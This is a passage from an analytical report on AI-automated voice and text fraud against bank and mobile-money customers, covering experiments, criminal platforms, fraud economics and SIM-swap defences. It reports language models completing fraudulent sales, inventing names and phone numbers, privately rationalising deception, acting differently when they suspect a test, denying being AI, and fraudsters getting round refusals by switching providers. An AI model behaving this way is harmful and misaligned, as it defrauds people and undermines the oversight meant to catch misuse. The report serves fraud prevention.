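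The type of information mattered too. Of the 80 volunteers asked for the chief executive's number, 49 gave it, compared with 40 of the 80 asked for the social security number and 35 of the 80 asked for the password, the closest thing in the experiment to a PIN or an SMS code. Even in the group with the strongest warning, 6 of the 20 people whom ViKing asked for a password disclosed it.

ViKing might have got more passwords if it had handled pauses better. When volunteers spelled something out character by character, it often treated a pause as the end of the answer and interrupted. This would have made it harder to collect a six-digit code from a customer, but it was a fault of one early system, and those on sale today may not share it.

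Of the 116 volunteers who kept the information safe, 61 refused outright and 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking for the request by email. In the other seven cases, the volunteer gave false information or the system broke down. The 48 who put the caller off followed an office routine that works whether or not the caller is honest, so they did not have to decide which was true. A customer who hangs up and calls her bank herself does much the same.

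It is uncertain how well the 52% carries over to real victims. The researchers paid the volunteers to take the calls and excluded people who let them go to an answering machine, whereas many real targets never pick up. The secrets were also invented. People might guard their own money more carefully, but a caller who claims to be stopping a theft relies on fear, which an invented password doesn't create. Figueiredo and colleagues warn against extrapolating. The trend across the four groups is more reliable than any single percentage.

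### Recognising a synthetic voice

After the calls, the researchers told the volunteers that the callers had been software and asked whether they had noticed. About 82% said they had recognised an AI immediately or after a few exchanges. Some of them may have realised it only in hindsight, but if the answers are accurate, at least 81 of the 240 knew they were talking to a machine and gave it the information anyway.

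A customer who notices a synthetic voice can't tell from it whether the caller is honest, because companies also use automated calls for legitimate purposes. Fraudsters who use OTP bots take advantage of this.

A person who answers a scam call may not notice that the caller is an AI. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short clips to 22 American adults. Each clip was the opening of a scam call about a bank account, taxes, a lottery or a prize. Human speakers recorded half of the clips, and a commercial speech program generated the other half from the same scripts. Listeners labelled each clip "human", "AI" or "unsure".

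They were right 37.5% of the time, with every "unsure" counted as a wrong answer. Someone choosing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time, which is a fairer benchmark than the 50% implied when Bhatti and colleagues describe the result as worse than random guessing. A separate, sounder analysis, which allowed for any general leaning towards one answer, found almost no ability to tell AI clips from human ones. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips.

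The listeners took hesitations, "um" and audible breathing as signs of a person. The researchers had written the same hesitations into both versions, so these clues did not help listeners tell them apart. Many listeners were confident in their wrong answers. Training made little difference, as the nine who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes got 9.6 clips wrong on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

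ViKing's volunteers may have done better because they were in a conversation. Several complained of slow replies or of a caller who talked over them, faults that a 15-second recording doesn't have. Faster software would remove these clues from live calls too. Advice to listen for a robotic voice is therefore likely to become less useful, and it may do harm if customers conclude that a natural-sounding caller is genuine.

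### AI callers and human callers

Neither experiment shows whether an AI agent is more or less persuasive than a human fraudster. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) compared the two on a much larger scale in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. They gave 4,100 American adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls, some with AI voices and some with human ones, and asked whether they would do what the caller wanted.

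Overall, 16.5% of people said they would or might comply, and the share reached 36% when the caller posed as a relative in distress. Listeners rated the best AI voices about as highly as the human ones, and sometimes slightly higher. The best predictor of whether people would comply was how persuasive they found the caller.

These are survey answers, and many people who answered "might" would have hung up on a real call. But the study may also have missed people whom a live caller could have persuaded by responding to their doubts. These problems affect the comparison between voices less, because all the participants faced the same artificial situation. That comparison suggests that software can match a human caller. Heiding and colleagues found no sign of superhuman persuasion, so they see cheap automation as the main danger.

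A smaller experiment did find an advantage for the AI. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which fraudsters befriend someone by text for weeks before steering them into a fake investment. For a week, 22 people chatted daily on WhatsApp with two new acquaintances. They believed both were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each acquaintance asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 did so for the AI agent and four for the human. Participants also reported trusting the AI agent more and sent it most of their messages.

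The gap is large, but it does not show that AI agents outperform human fraudsters in general. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas a professional would have months of practice. The two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some participants may have preferred one app. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and those who stayed had been told to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the agent did not have to win their attention. The agent also had a week to earn trust, while a fraudster who wants a texted code has only minutes.

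During the week, nearly all the participants who grew suspicious dismissed their suspicions. Afterwards, when the researchers told them that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. This is also a good reason to doubt the 82% in the ViKing experiment.

Contests at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, have tested AI callers on people who did not know they were part of a contest. IT Brew (2024) reported on a match there between two experienced human callers and an AI voice agent. IBM's *John Henry vs. the chatbot* gives the perspective of Stephanie Carruthers, one of the human callers, and Carpenter (2024), in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, gives the perspective of someone who built the AI agent. The conference later held a contest for AI callers alone. The winning team's account, DirectDefense's *Hacking the Human Voice*,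 stresses that the team used products anyone could buy.

The contests have an advantage over laboratory studies because the people who answered had not volunteered for an experiment. But a few calls by hand-picked teams cannot establish a success rate, and one match falls far short of proving the claim in Carpenter's title. These accounts also come largely from companies that sell security training or testing.

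### Ten models as dishonest sellers

The largest set of conversations involved no people. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026), who works for the security company F-Secure, had ten language models play a seller who offers free garden furniture on an online marketplace and asks for a delivery fee in advance. In this familiar scam, the furniture never arrives. Squire described the seller's job plainly to the models and did not try to defeat their safeguards.

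Each model also played the buyer, in four versions. The credulous buyer needed only to know where to send the money. The progressive buyer also wanted a delivery date and stable terms. The cautious buyer disliked paying in advance but could be reassured, for example by paying half on delivery. The guarded buyer wanted evidence of a real person she could find again. Every model had 30 conversations with each buyer, for a total of 1,200.

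The simulated buyer paid in advance in 737 conversations, or 61%. The table shows the outcomes of each model's 120 conversations, leaving out five that were inconclusive.

| Model playing the seller | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer walked away | Seller refused or warned the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 2 | 13 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 102 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
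| Kimi K3 | 99 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 92 | 1 | 26 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 89 | 12 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark | 58 | 1 | 6 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 88 | 0 | 7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

The guarded buyer paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the model went along with the scam, compared with 87% to 92% for the other three buyers, and she was the only one who ever walked away. The most willing sellers sometimes got her to pay by making up a name and a phone number. She paid in all 16 conversations in which Kimi gave her an invented number.

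A real shopper could have called the number, but Squire had told both sides that they could not make calls, so the simulated buyer had to accept or reject it without testing it. As with a human impostor, a name, staff number or callback number that the caller supplies does not prove to a bank customer who the caller is. To check, she needs a number from another source, such as the back of her card.

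### Why a model buyer is not a person

Squire decided in advance what would make each buyer pay, so the 61% does not measure how often people would pay, and Squire does not present it that way. The cautious buyer's instructions listed a split payment among the things that would reassure her, and the seller's instructions included an offer to split the payment, so her 92% mostly shows that both models followed their instructions.

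Every simulated buyer wanted the furniture, whereas a real buyer may get bored, find a better offer, ask a relative or forget to reply. Real buyers may also need the money for rent or have lost money to a stranger before. The simulated buyers were also told they were in a simulation, which may have made them more cooperative.

Because the same model played both seller and buyer, the results don't show whether the seller was skilful or the buyer was gullible. A model trained to be wary of scams might be a suspicious buyer, which would make it look harmless as a seller.

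Some of the buyers made mistakes for reasons that wouldn't apply to a person. Muse Spark, playing the seller, often dropped its role and warned the buyer about the scam. In one conversation, the buyer was also Muse Spark, and it dismissed the warning as a planted instruction, because developers train models to ignore text that tries to change their orders. The seller then went back to its pitch and the buyer paid.

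The simulation is much better evidence about sellers, because a criminal could use the same models that Squire tested. Several of these models will carry a short fraudulent conversation through to payment, usually in three or four exchanges and at a cost of a cent or two.

### What criminals are using

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-baiting operations in South-East Asia, many of them trafficked workers whom gangs had forced to chat with targets. From late 2024 the researchers asked specifically about AI. All 34 people they interviewed after that described using ChatGPT daily to translate messages, polish them and draft replies. None reported software that handled the whole trust-building conversation on its own. The main reason was that forced labour was still cheaper. Senior staff took over to extract the money.

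These interviews are good evidence of how fraudsters work with AI day to day, but they end in 2025. Security companies have since examined several services marketed as automating more of the conversation.

Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes ATHR, a platform that criminals could buy for $4,000 plus a tenth of their profits. Its users send emails that imitate security alerts from companies such as Google or the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and contain a phone number but no link. Victims who call reach either a human fraudster or an AI voice agent. The agent talks them through a fictitious security problem and asks for a six-digit code, while the fraudster can steer them through a fake login page.

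This arrangement weakens the otherwise effective advice to hang up on unsolicited calls, because people who follow it are not on their guard when they make the call themselves. They are safe only if they ignore the number in the email and look up the company's own number.

Abnormal's researchers saw the platform's control screens, which showed 243 interactions and 12 active sessions, the agent's script, and some captured email addresses and passwords. The screens do not show whether the AI agent or a human handled those sessions, whether they included tests, or whether anyone lost money. The claim that one person can run campaigns against several brands without trained callers describes the product's design, and its seller would want buyers to believe it. Abnormal also has a commercial interest, because it sells protection against fraudulent email.

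According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover AI-powered vishing platform*, the firm Mirage Security found that another service, p1bot, cost $399 a month and let a fraudster phone someone and play clips in a synthetic voice. The victim hears what seems to be a bank's automated menu. Although p1bot is billed as an AI platform, a person chooses which clip comes next, so it is closer to an OTP bot with a better voice than to an AI voice agent.

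Mirage learned this by reading the code that the p1bot website sent to visitors' browsers, without opening an account or placing a call. Its findings are therefore reliable about what the service could do, but they document no victims.

Balonx Sistema, which targeted customers of more than 20 Mexican financial institutions, rented out fake bank pages that a fraudster could control live. He could ask the victim for the texted code as soon as the real bank sent it, and could also prompt her to install a "protection" app that gave him control of her phone. Group-IB, a security company, could study Balonx in unusual detail because the developer had left program code exposed online.

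A separate part of Balonx, called CallFlow, was an AI voice agent that posed as a bank representative named Carolina. Group-IB found its code, its login page, a control panel with campaigns aimed at several banks, and a list of phone numbers linked to one of them. This is stronger evidence than an advertisement because someone had evidently prepared to call real people. CallFlow was still in development. Its panel let managers listen to calls, so its operators expected to supervise it to some extent.

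Group-IB counted more than 1,100 victims of the whole Balonx platform since at least October 2025, but it does not attribute any of them to Carolina's calls. Two of its other claims go beyond its evidence. It says one operator could run hundreds of calls at once, although the system handled 30 by default. It also says most victims could not tell the agent from a human, but it did not test this.

A Spanish case comes closer to linking a synthetic voice with stolen money. Group-IB reported that a group called GXC Team rented out fake bank pages and automated calls in which an AI voice asked customers for their codes. Spanish authorities attribute millions of euros in losses to the group, which operated for nearly two years before a takedown. That total covers everything the group did, not only the calls, and the calls seem to have delivered generated messages without any conversation.

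Other fraudsters use AI but do not have it make the calls. Tarre (2026), in *Elastic finds AI-assisted banking fraud ring in Mexico*, reported that a gang had apparently written much of its malicious software with a language model and then pushed victims into phone-based fraud. The security company Elastic, which traced the gang, found that its members used AI in their everyday work, but found no autonomous agents.

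### Mobile-money customers and operator staff

None of the targets named in the reports on ATHR, p1bot and Balonx are mobile-money customers or telephone operator employees. The services reflect where their sellers expected to find money. ATHR's fake pages imitated cryptocurrency exchanges and email providers, and p1bot's ready-made voices spoke English, French and Spanish.

This is weak evidence about whether anyone has used an AI voice agent against wallet customers. The security companies were studying particular products, and INTERPOL's survey suggests that few African investigators would recognise such an agent. A victim who describes a polite young woman from customer care gives the police no reason to suspect software.

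ATHR and Balonx would also need some changes, because they pair the phone call with a fake web page, which a market trader with a basic handset cannot open. A voice agent would have to get both the code and the PIN from her by talking. Human callers already do this, and the experiments give no reason to think software could not, but none of them tested it on wallet customers.

The ViKing experiment is more relevant to operator staff, because its volunteers played employees who answer calls from strangers and want to be helpful. A third of them gave in even after the strongest warning. The Princeton researchers' assistants did not need to be eloquent to get American operators to move a number. An AI voice agent could probably manage a similar conversation, though neither experiment tested one on an operator's real staff.

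### How the providers' safeguards performed

Companies that make language models and synthetic voices can train their models to refuse to help with fraud. They can also scan conversations for signs of fraud and close the accounts of people who misuse the models.

AI models' refusals have been unreliable from the start. The model behind ViKing at first would not produce a usable conversation when the researchers asked it to deceive people, but they still made their 720 calls with it. In Squire's test more than two years later, Grok refused all 120 times, nearly always in its first message, while GLM, Nemotron and Qwen never refused.

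Counting refusals can also mislead. Claude Opus refused only three times, but in 88 conversations it agreed that the buyer should pay on delivery, so the buyer risked nothing. GPT and Claude Sonnet did the same for the guarded buyer. Squire therefore concludes that the leading closed models refuse or sell honestly, but this is too generous to GPT and Sonnet. The three easier buyers paid GPT in all 90 of their conversations and Sonnet in 78, so the safeguard mostly protected the buyer who needed it least.

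In 472 conversations, the seller identified the exchange as a possible scam in its messages or written reasoning. The buyer kept her money in 339 of these and paid in the other 133. In nearly all of the 133, the seller's reasoning stayed in a private log that the buyer could not see. Some models reasoned that they were honest sellers who would deliver the furniture, which did not exist. Squire also found signs in 90 conversations that the seller suspected a test, mostly with Opus and Kimi. The models that suspected a test were mostly the ones that declined to go along, so real criminals might meet less resistance than Squire did.

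Harmful-content filters did no better with friendly conversations. Gressel and colleagues tested three tools that developers use to check what their software writes on artificial scam dialogues. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 98% of the tax scams and 76% of the overpayment scams, but it did not correctly flag any romance-baiting. Tools from OpenAI and Google, which mainly check for abusive language, did not correctly flag any scams. A caller pretending to be from a bank's fraud department falls somewhere between these examples, since he is urgent but also kind.

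Gressel and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were playing a human character whether they were AI. They asked 300 times in total, and none of the models admitted it. The researchers informed the providers in August 2025.

Closing accounts worked better in the one case described here. Mirage Security reported p1bot to ElevenLabs, the company whose voices it used, and ElevenLabs investigated the abusive accounts and took action. But it was acting on an outside tip, and p1bot was already on sale. CallFlow also ran on commercial services from OpenAI and ElevenLabs, so those companies could in principle have cut it off too.

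If an AI model resists helping with fraud, the fraudster can try another provider. The security company Rapid7 uncovered a phishing operation whose operator switched providers when a model began to resist parts of the work.

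## How automated conversation changes the costs and returns of fraud

Cheap conversation leads to more theft only if it makes more attempts pay. A simple formula gives the average result of one attempt:

expected return = chance of success × sum kept − cost of the attempt

A fraudster gains from another attempt as long as the chance of success multiplied by the sum he would keep exceeds the cost of the attempt. That sum may be far less than the victim lost, because he pays his helpers and a bank or wallet provider takes back whatever it can. An AI agent that holds the conversation lowers the cost of each attempt. It may also change the chance of success, though in experiments so far software has roughly matched human callers.

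### Why expensive conversation protected people

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used a formula of this kind to explain why emails that promise a share of a secret fortune so often mention Nigeria. In one online collection of such emails, 51% did, although many people already associate the country with scams. The scammers invented safety-deposit boxes and narrow escapes from death, so they could presumably have invented a less suspicious location.

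Herley explains why a fraudster might tell an absurd story. An email costs almost nothing to send, but the fraudster has to put a lot of work into anyone who answers, and all of it is wasted if that person backs out at the last moment. An absurd story puts such people off at the start. It also loses some who would have paid, but those who still answer are more likely to be worth the effort.

Herley calculated that approaching everyone is profitable only if the share of people who would fall for the fraud is greater than C / (G + C), where C is the cost of an attempt and G is the net gain from a successful one. If one person in 100 would fall for it, each success has to bring a net gain of at least 99 times the cost of an attempt. That is $1,980 if an attempt costs $20, Herley's illustrative figure, but less than $40 if it costs 39 cents, the estimated cost of a ViKing call.

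Few mobile-money customers are likely to have $1,980 in their wallets, since their average transaction is $16.9. Small balances gave customers some protection when every theft took a skilled person's time. Cheap automated calls weaken that protection. A thief gains little from stealing a small balance, but a customer who keeps all her money in her wallet can lose everything.

The cost of conversation also protected many people who would have fallen for a fraud, because a fraudster who cannot afford to approach everyone picks only the most promising people. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 100,000 would pay, and a success brings in 100 times the cost of an attempt. Even a fraudster who can tell a likely victim from an unlikely one 95% of the time makes the most money by approaching only about 3.5% of those who would pay. The others are safe because finding them among all the people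 who would say no would cost more than they would bring in. If conversation cost nothing, he could approach everyone, as senders of spam already do.

Automation also weakens the effect of public warnings. In another of Herley's examples, the share of people who would fall for a fraud drops from 10% to 1%. The number of victims falls 24-fold instead of tenfold, because the fraudster also gives up on many people who are still vulnerable. Herley calculated that when vulnerable people are already rare, a tenfold drop in their share can cut the number of victims 1,000-fold. If attempts were free, the fraudster would keep calling everyone, and the number of victims would fall only tenfold. That would still be a great improvement, but other people's caution would no longer protect those who are still vulnerable.

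Cheap attempts also let beginners keep going after many failures. A fraudster who succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 37% chance of getting nothing from his first 1,000. Those failures would cost him $20,000 at $20 per attempt, which may make him give up, but only about $390 at 39 cents per attempt.

An increase in the number of fraudsters would not necessarily raise what each one earns. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, pointed out that almost anyone can take up password theft, so newcomers keep arriving as long as there is money in it. They also reduce the total amount that can be stolen, because banks and customers become more careful as attacks become more common. Customers may therefore get many more fraudulent calls even if the average fraudster earns no more than before.

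### What the published figures cover

The best-known figures on the cost of automated fraud, and on what it brings in, each measure something different.

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ViKing: $0.39 a call | Phone line, speech software and language model for a call of just under two minutes | Building the system, finding phone numbers, people who never pick up |
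| ViKing: $0.50 to $1.16 per success | The cost of a call divided by the success rate | Any real money, since the secrets were invented |
| Simulated furniture scam: about 2.5 cents per payment | Language models playing both seller and buyer | Real buyers, marketplace accounts, moving the money |
| ATHR: $4,000 plus 10% of profits | What the seller asked for | Whether anyone paid it, and what buyers earned |
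| JokerOTP: about £270 per use | Estimated losses divided by the number of times criminals used the tool | What the thieves kept, and what they spent |

A ViKing call cost 39 cents at 2024 prices, of which the synthetic voice accounted for 28 cents. Figueiredo and colleagues calculated the cost per success by dividing the cost of a call by the success rates in the least and the most strongly warned groups. Their data give a range of $0.50 to $1.16, although the paper's conclusion reports $0.38 to $1.13.

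They also suggest that warnings might deter fraudsters by more than doubling the cost of each success. That seems unlikely, since the extra cost is 66 cents. The warnings were worth giving because they more than halved the number of people who gave in.

Squire spent $18.12 on 1,200 simulated conversations, but a real fraudster would pay only for the seller's side. The seller's side cost from under half a cent to about 13 cents per payment, depending on the model. These figures exclude the cost of a marketplace account that moderators don't delete and of a way to move the money.

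An asking price like ATHR's is weak evidence of what anyone pays. In 2011, Florêncio and Herley knew of no published account that had observed a completed sale on criminal forums, where posting is free and cheating is common. OTP Agency's prices are better evidence, because British police found that thousands of fraudsters used the site.

Multiplying JokerOTP's £270 by ViKing's success rate and subtracting the price of a call would not give a meaningful profit forecast. The £270 is already an average over successful and failed uses, so multiplying it by a success rate would count the failures twice. It is also what victims lost, not what thieves kept. The two figures come from different situations, since JokerOTP's users usually needed a victim's password before they could start, whereas ViKing's volunteers gave away invented secrets. A forecast would also need the price of stolen data, the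 helpers' share, the proportion of money that banks recover and the risk of prison, all for the same kind of fraud.

### Conversation was already cheap

According to INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), AI became "the core operational driver" of cybercrime in Africa in 2025. Help Net Security's *AI platform ATHR makes voice phishing a one-person job* reports that ATHR removes the need for human callers "entirely".

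But fraudsters already had cheap ways to talk to people. By the lowest estimate of OTP Agency's earnings, its customers paid about £1.40 a call, including the owner's profit. They could start for £30, much less than ATHR's entry price of $4,000.

Scam centres also had cheap labour. Squire cites UN investigators' estimate that gangs forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams in South-East Asia and elsewhere. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this labour was cheaper than software. In INTERPOL's survey, 72% of African countries reported scam centres. Of all the countries surveyed, 25% called them very or extremely present, about a third moderately present and 14% slightly present. These figures reflect officials' impressions, not counts of centres or workers.

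Neither Figueiredo and colleagues nor Squire estimated the cost of a human caller, so their figures show that software is cheap but not how much a gang would save by switching to it.

Automation probably changes more for a fraudster who has no staff. A scripted bot cannot answer questions, and a scam centre needs a building, guards and managers, but one person can run a language model that improvises. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) predict a similar change for computer break-ins. Attackers have had to choose between putting great effort into one rich target and using the same crude attack on millions of people. Carlini and colleagues argue that cheap language models will let attackers tailor the attack to each of many victims. This fits phone fraud quite well, since an AI agent can respond to each customer's worries.

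Carlini and colleagues also argue that unreliable software is good enough for crime, because if its mistakes make 10% of attempts fail, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. This argument fits phone fraud less well, because a failed call can lose the attacker more than the value of that call. A customer who sees through a clumsy caller may ring her provider, which can then warn other customers and watch for the next attempt.

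Fraudsters who could previously afford only recorded messages can now use AI to hold improvised conversations. This matters especially for customers with small balances, but fraudsters also need other things to steal the money.

### Stolen data and local languages

A fraudster using an AI agent, like one using an OTP bot, needs the victim's password to get into her bank account. Thieves seem to have plenty of such data. INTERPOL, citing the security company S2W, reports that African material on dark-web forums grew by 62% in a year and consisted mainly of identity documents, SIM card PINs, bank logins and mobile-money account details.

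Software can also make stolen data more useful. Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from Enron, a collapsed American energy company, for passwords. A standard scanning tool found just over 300, and nearly a third of what it flagged was wrong. A language model found more than 600, with an error rate below 5%, so a lack of data is unlikely to hold fraudsters back. But the language model cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the standard tool, so a thief would not always find it worthwhile.

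Language may be a bigger obstacle. Figueiredo and colleagues recruited only people whose main language was English, because several of ViKing's components focused on English. Squire's conversations were also in English, and p1bot's ready-made voices were all for European languages. None of this shows how a voice agent would cope with a trader who speaks Twi, Hausa, Luganda or Bengali, or who switches between Swahili and English mid-sentence. The software would have to understand her on a noisy line and speak convincingly.

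Good software would make the biggest difference to gangs that want to call people whose language none of them speaks. Local fraudsters can already call people in their own language.

Providers should not rely on language barriers to protect customers. Banks and operators have good reason to want speech software that works in their customers' languages, and criminals can use the same commercial products, as p1bot's operators did.

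### Calling customers and calling the operator

A call to a customer gives the thief access to at most one person's account, and many calls fail. He therefore needs many conversations, so software that makes them cheap helps him a great deal.

An AI agent would save a thief little work per number on calls to an operator's support line, because one or two calls may be enough to take over a number and they can take very little skill, as the Princeton experiment showed. INTERPOL reports that criminals often hijack SIM cards by deceiving customer-service staff. Bribed employees and lenient street vendors make hijacking even easier.

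Software would add persistence. An AI agent could keep contacting a company and guessing at answers, as Beth's thieves did with Lebara, for as long as someone paid to run it. Where operators accept requests online, it would not need a voice.

But the operator can defend itself more easily than its customers can. A thousand customers who each get one strange call are unlikely to tell each other, whereas a thousand strange calls to an operator all reach the same company. The operator can count wrong answers and lock an account after a few of them. It can also change its rules for every employee at once, which is far easier than changing the habits of millions of customers.

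Slowing staff down might also help. Figueiredo and colleagues found that longer calls succeeded slightly less often, and they suggest that people had more time to notice something wrong. But the agent ended a call once it had the secret, which could also explain why successful calls were shorter, averaging 92 seconds compared with 109 seconds for all calls that sought a secret. A better argument for delay is that many volunteers protected the secret by putting the caller off.

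### Getting the money out

Florêncio and Herley argue that the hardest part of robbing a bank account is keeping the money. They note that American banks promise refunds to customers whose accounts thieves empty online. If it were easy to make transfers that couldn't be traced or reversed, any customer could send away her own savings, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks can afford the promise only if they can reverse most disputed transfers or find out who received the money. In five thefts the paper lists, from American businesses and a charity, banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million taken.

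The thief therefore needs a money mule, someone who receives stolen money in her own account and passes it on. In the paper's example, he sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule who believes she has a real job. She keeps $900 as commission and wires him $8,100 in a transfer that nobody can reverse. When the bank discovers the theft, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, so the $8,100 loss falls on her instead of the account holder.

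Banks quickly freeze accounts that receive stolen money, so thieves keep needing new ones. The network equipment company Cisco estimated in 2010 that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every mule available to use them. *Phishing and Money Mules* also identifies recruiting mules as the bottleneck, but it adds little independent support because it is another Microsoft Research paper.

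ATHR's price is consistent with this, since its seller let buyers keep 90% of their profits. If software that talks to victims were the scarce input, the seller would presumably have asked for a larger share or kept the software for himself. Florêncio and Herley drew a similar conclusion from stolen bank logins, which sellers offered for 5% or less of the account balance. Both inferences rest on asking prices, so they are suggestive at best.

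Florêncio and Herley limited their argument to American consumers' bank accounts, and mobile money works differently. A provider that does not promise refunds has less reason to make transfers reversible. A thief's accomplice can also withdraw the money as cash from a nearby agent, possibly before the customer notices. Cashing out is therefore probably easier from a wallet than from an American bank account, and the customer is more likely to bear the loss.

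But the thief still needs somewhere to send the money, and KYC checks link each wallet to a registered person. The Fuliza case and the thousands of identity cards and SIM cards that detectives seized in November 2025 suggest that Kenyan gangs go to a lot of trouble to get wallets. Some of the SIM cards may have been for making calls, but gangs would hardly need so many if a few wallets were enough. Limits on how much each wallet can hold or send mean that gangs need more of them.

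An AI agent could probably help recruit mules, since recruiters mostly use fake job offers. Many people would be easy to persuade. INTERPOL cites a survey of Africans who had encountered fraud, in which almost 77% had heard of money muling but only 12% understood that it could get them into legal trouble. Still, every recruit has to be a real person with an account. Brian Krebs, who interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most received only one transfer. Automated conversation would help gangs find mules faster, but it would not keep each mule usable for longer.

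Freezing the receiving account can also stop a theft after the deception has worked. INTERPOL describes a case in Senegal in which the authorities did this to stop an attempt to divert $7.9 million from a petroleum company by email fraud.

The evidence suggests that receiving accounts now limit phone fraud more than conversation does, although most of that evidence comes from banks, not mobile money. Under the formula, when an attempt costs almost nothing, adding a few cents to its cost achieves little, so a defence has to reduce the chance of success or the sum the thief keeps.

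Herley suggested wasting fraudsters' time with decoys, people who play along and never pay. A decoy who keeps an AI agent talking costs the fraudster only cents. But in scams where victims send the money themselves, the decoy may still learn which wallet the money is supposed to go to, and the provider can freeze that wallet.

Freezing wallets quickly could deter theft as well as save the money in them. If a provider freezes the wallet that received the stolen money after the first theft, the thief needs a new registered identity for each successful theft, and making more calls does not reduce that cost. If an identity costs more than the balance he steals, small wallets are not worth robbing even when calls are free. Customers with little money would then regain some of the protection they had before automation made scam calls cheap.

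Providers would have to freeze wallets carefully, because a trader whose wallet they freeze by mistake may be unable to buy stock. They would also need the power to act fast. According to INTERPOL, African financial institutions often spot suspicious transactions but cannot freeze accounts or block SIM swaps without a court order, which can take weeks or months. In that time, a thief can move the proceeds of many thefts through the same wallet, so he needs fewer identities to register wallets.

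## Making SIM replacement safer

A mobile operator has a chance to stop a SIM swap before any money is stolen, because a thief cannot take over a number until the operator moves it to a SIM card the thief holds. Freezing the wallet that receives the money helps only after the theft. The operator's defences have to withstand both bribed employees and callers, human or AI, who persuade honest employees to make the swap.

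### A lock the customer sets in advance

Safaricom customers can restrict replacement of their SIM card by dialling a short code, which works only from their own line. After that, according to Techarena (2022), they can replace the card only by taking their identity document to a Safaricom shop or care desk, or by calling customer care.

Once a customer has set the lock, a thief gains nothing by bribing an M-PESA agent, though a bribed shop employee can still pretend to have seen her identity document. A thief can also still phone customer care, as an AI voice agent would, and the lock's protection then depends on the questions customer care asks.

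Requiring a shop visit for every SIM replacement would be safer but harder on honest customers. Kenyan Digest's *How to block Safaricom SIM Swap at Agents to prevent possible fraud* (2022) explains that Safaricom let agents replace SIM cards to help people who live far from its shops. Those people lose the most by blocking replacement by agents, and many of them probably have no account other than their mobile money wallet.

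T-Mobile, which offered the Princeton researchers no extra protection in 2019, now has locks against both SIM changes and port-outs. According to EconoTimes' *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks*, the company says successful SIM swaps against its customers have fallen by more than 99% since 2022, and it credits the locks and better identity checks. A fall that large probably reflects a real improvement, but the figure is the company's own and does not separate the effect of the locks from that of the identity checks.

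### Proving who is asking

Requiring a fingerprint check in a shop stops an AI caller from getting a replacement SIM. It also stops a bribed employee if the software compares the print with a stored one and will not continue without a match. However, scanners break and some people's fingerprints do not read well, so operators need another way to serve those customers. If employees can choose when to use it, they can take bribes to skip the fingerprint check. Many service centres in Goma have no scanner at all, so the alternative is the normal procedure there.

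Remote checks are weaker. Most British SIM-swap fraudsters apply online. The operator could ask for a photograph or video of the customer's face, but INTERPOL lists deepfakes for identity fraud among the tools criminals now use.

Any biometric check also needs a trustworthy record to compare against, so the safety of SIM replacement depends partly on how new SIM cards are registered. Attempted mobile fraud in Tanzania fell 19% after registration became stricter, but this is poor evidence for fingerprint checks at replacement. The figure covers much more than SIM swaps, and Mwanaspoti reported that INTERPOL names Tanzania among the countries whose operators struggle to check biometrics in real time. Stricter registration may have worked by making it harder for fraudsters to get SIM cards for themselves.

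Nigeria requires subscribers to link each SIM card to their National Identification Number, which is tied to a government record with their fingerprints and photograph. An operator can check anyone requesting a replacement against that record, whatever ID card they show. If staff only ask for the number, a thief could buy it and pass the check. Kenyan police believe a suspect in the Fuliza case had access to the government's identity database.

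### Letting software decide

Safaricom uses a system called Single View, or View360, to counter both bribery and persuasion. Staff use one screen to verify a customer and replace her line, and the system runs 18 automated checks first. Safaricom told Mwanaspoti that these include roaming status, fraud patterns by location, and device activity, and that the system decides instead of the frontline agent.

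The theft from the Kenyan woman in the United States, reported by allAfrica, is the kind a roaming check can catch. If someone in Kenya asks to replace a SIM card that is connected to an American network, the software can detect the mismatch. GSMA's *What is SIM Swap* (2020) recommends comparing the two locations. An honest customer who loses her phone abroad and requests a replacement after flying home would also trigger the check.

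An AI agent cannot persuade the software, and a bribed employee cannot approve a request it rejects, but both can still influence the information it relies on. An employee who learns which requests the software approves can tell a thief when and where to apply. A caller can ask for a smaller change first, as Beth's thieves did when they got Lebara to remove her email address.

Safaricom credits the system with a 65% fall in fraudulent swaps. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed this, and the published statement gives neither the number of swaps nor the dates it compares. *Safaricom Says AI Blocks 94% of Fraud* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive said in October 2026 that AI stops 94% of attempted fraud in real time. That figure does not help confirm the fall in swaps because it covers fraud in general. It also depends on the total number of attempts,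 and the company can count only those it caught and those that victims reported.

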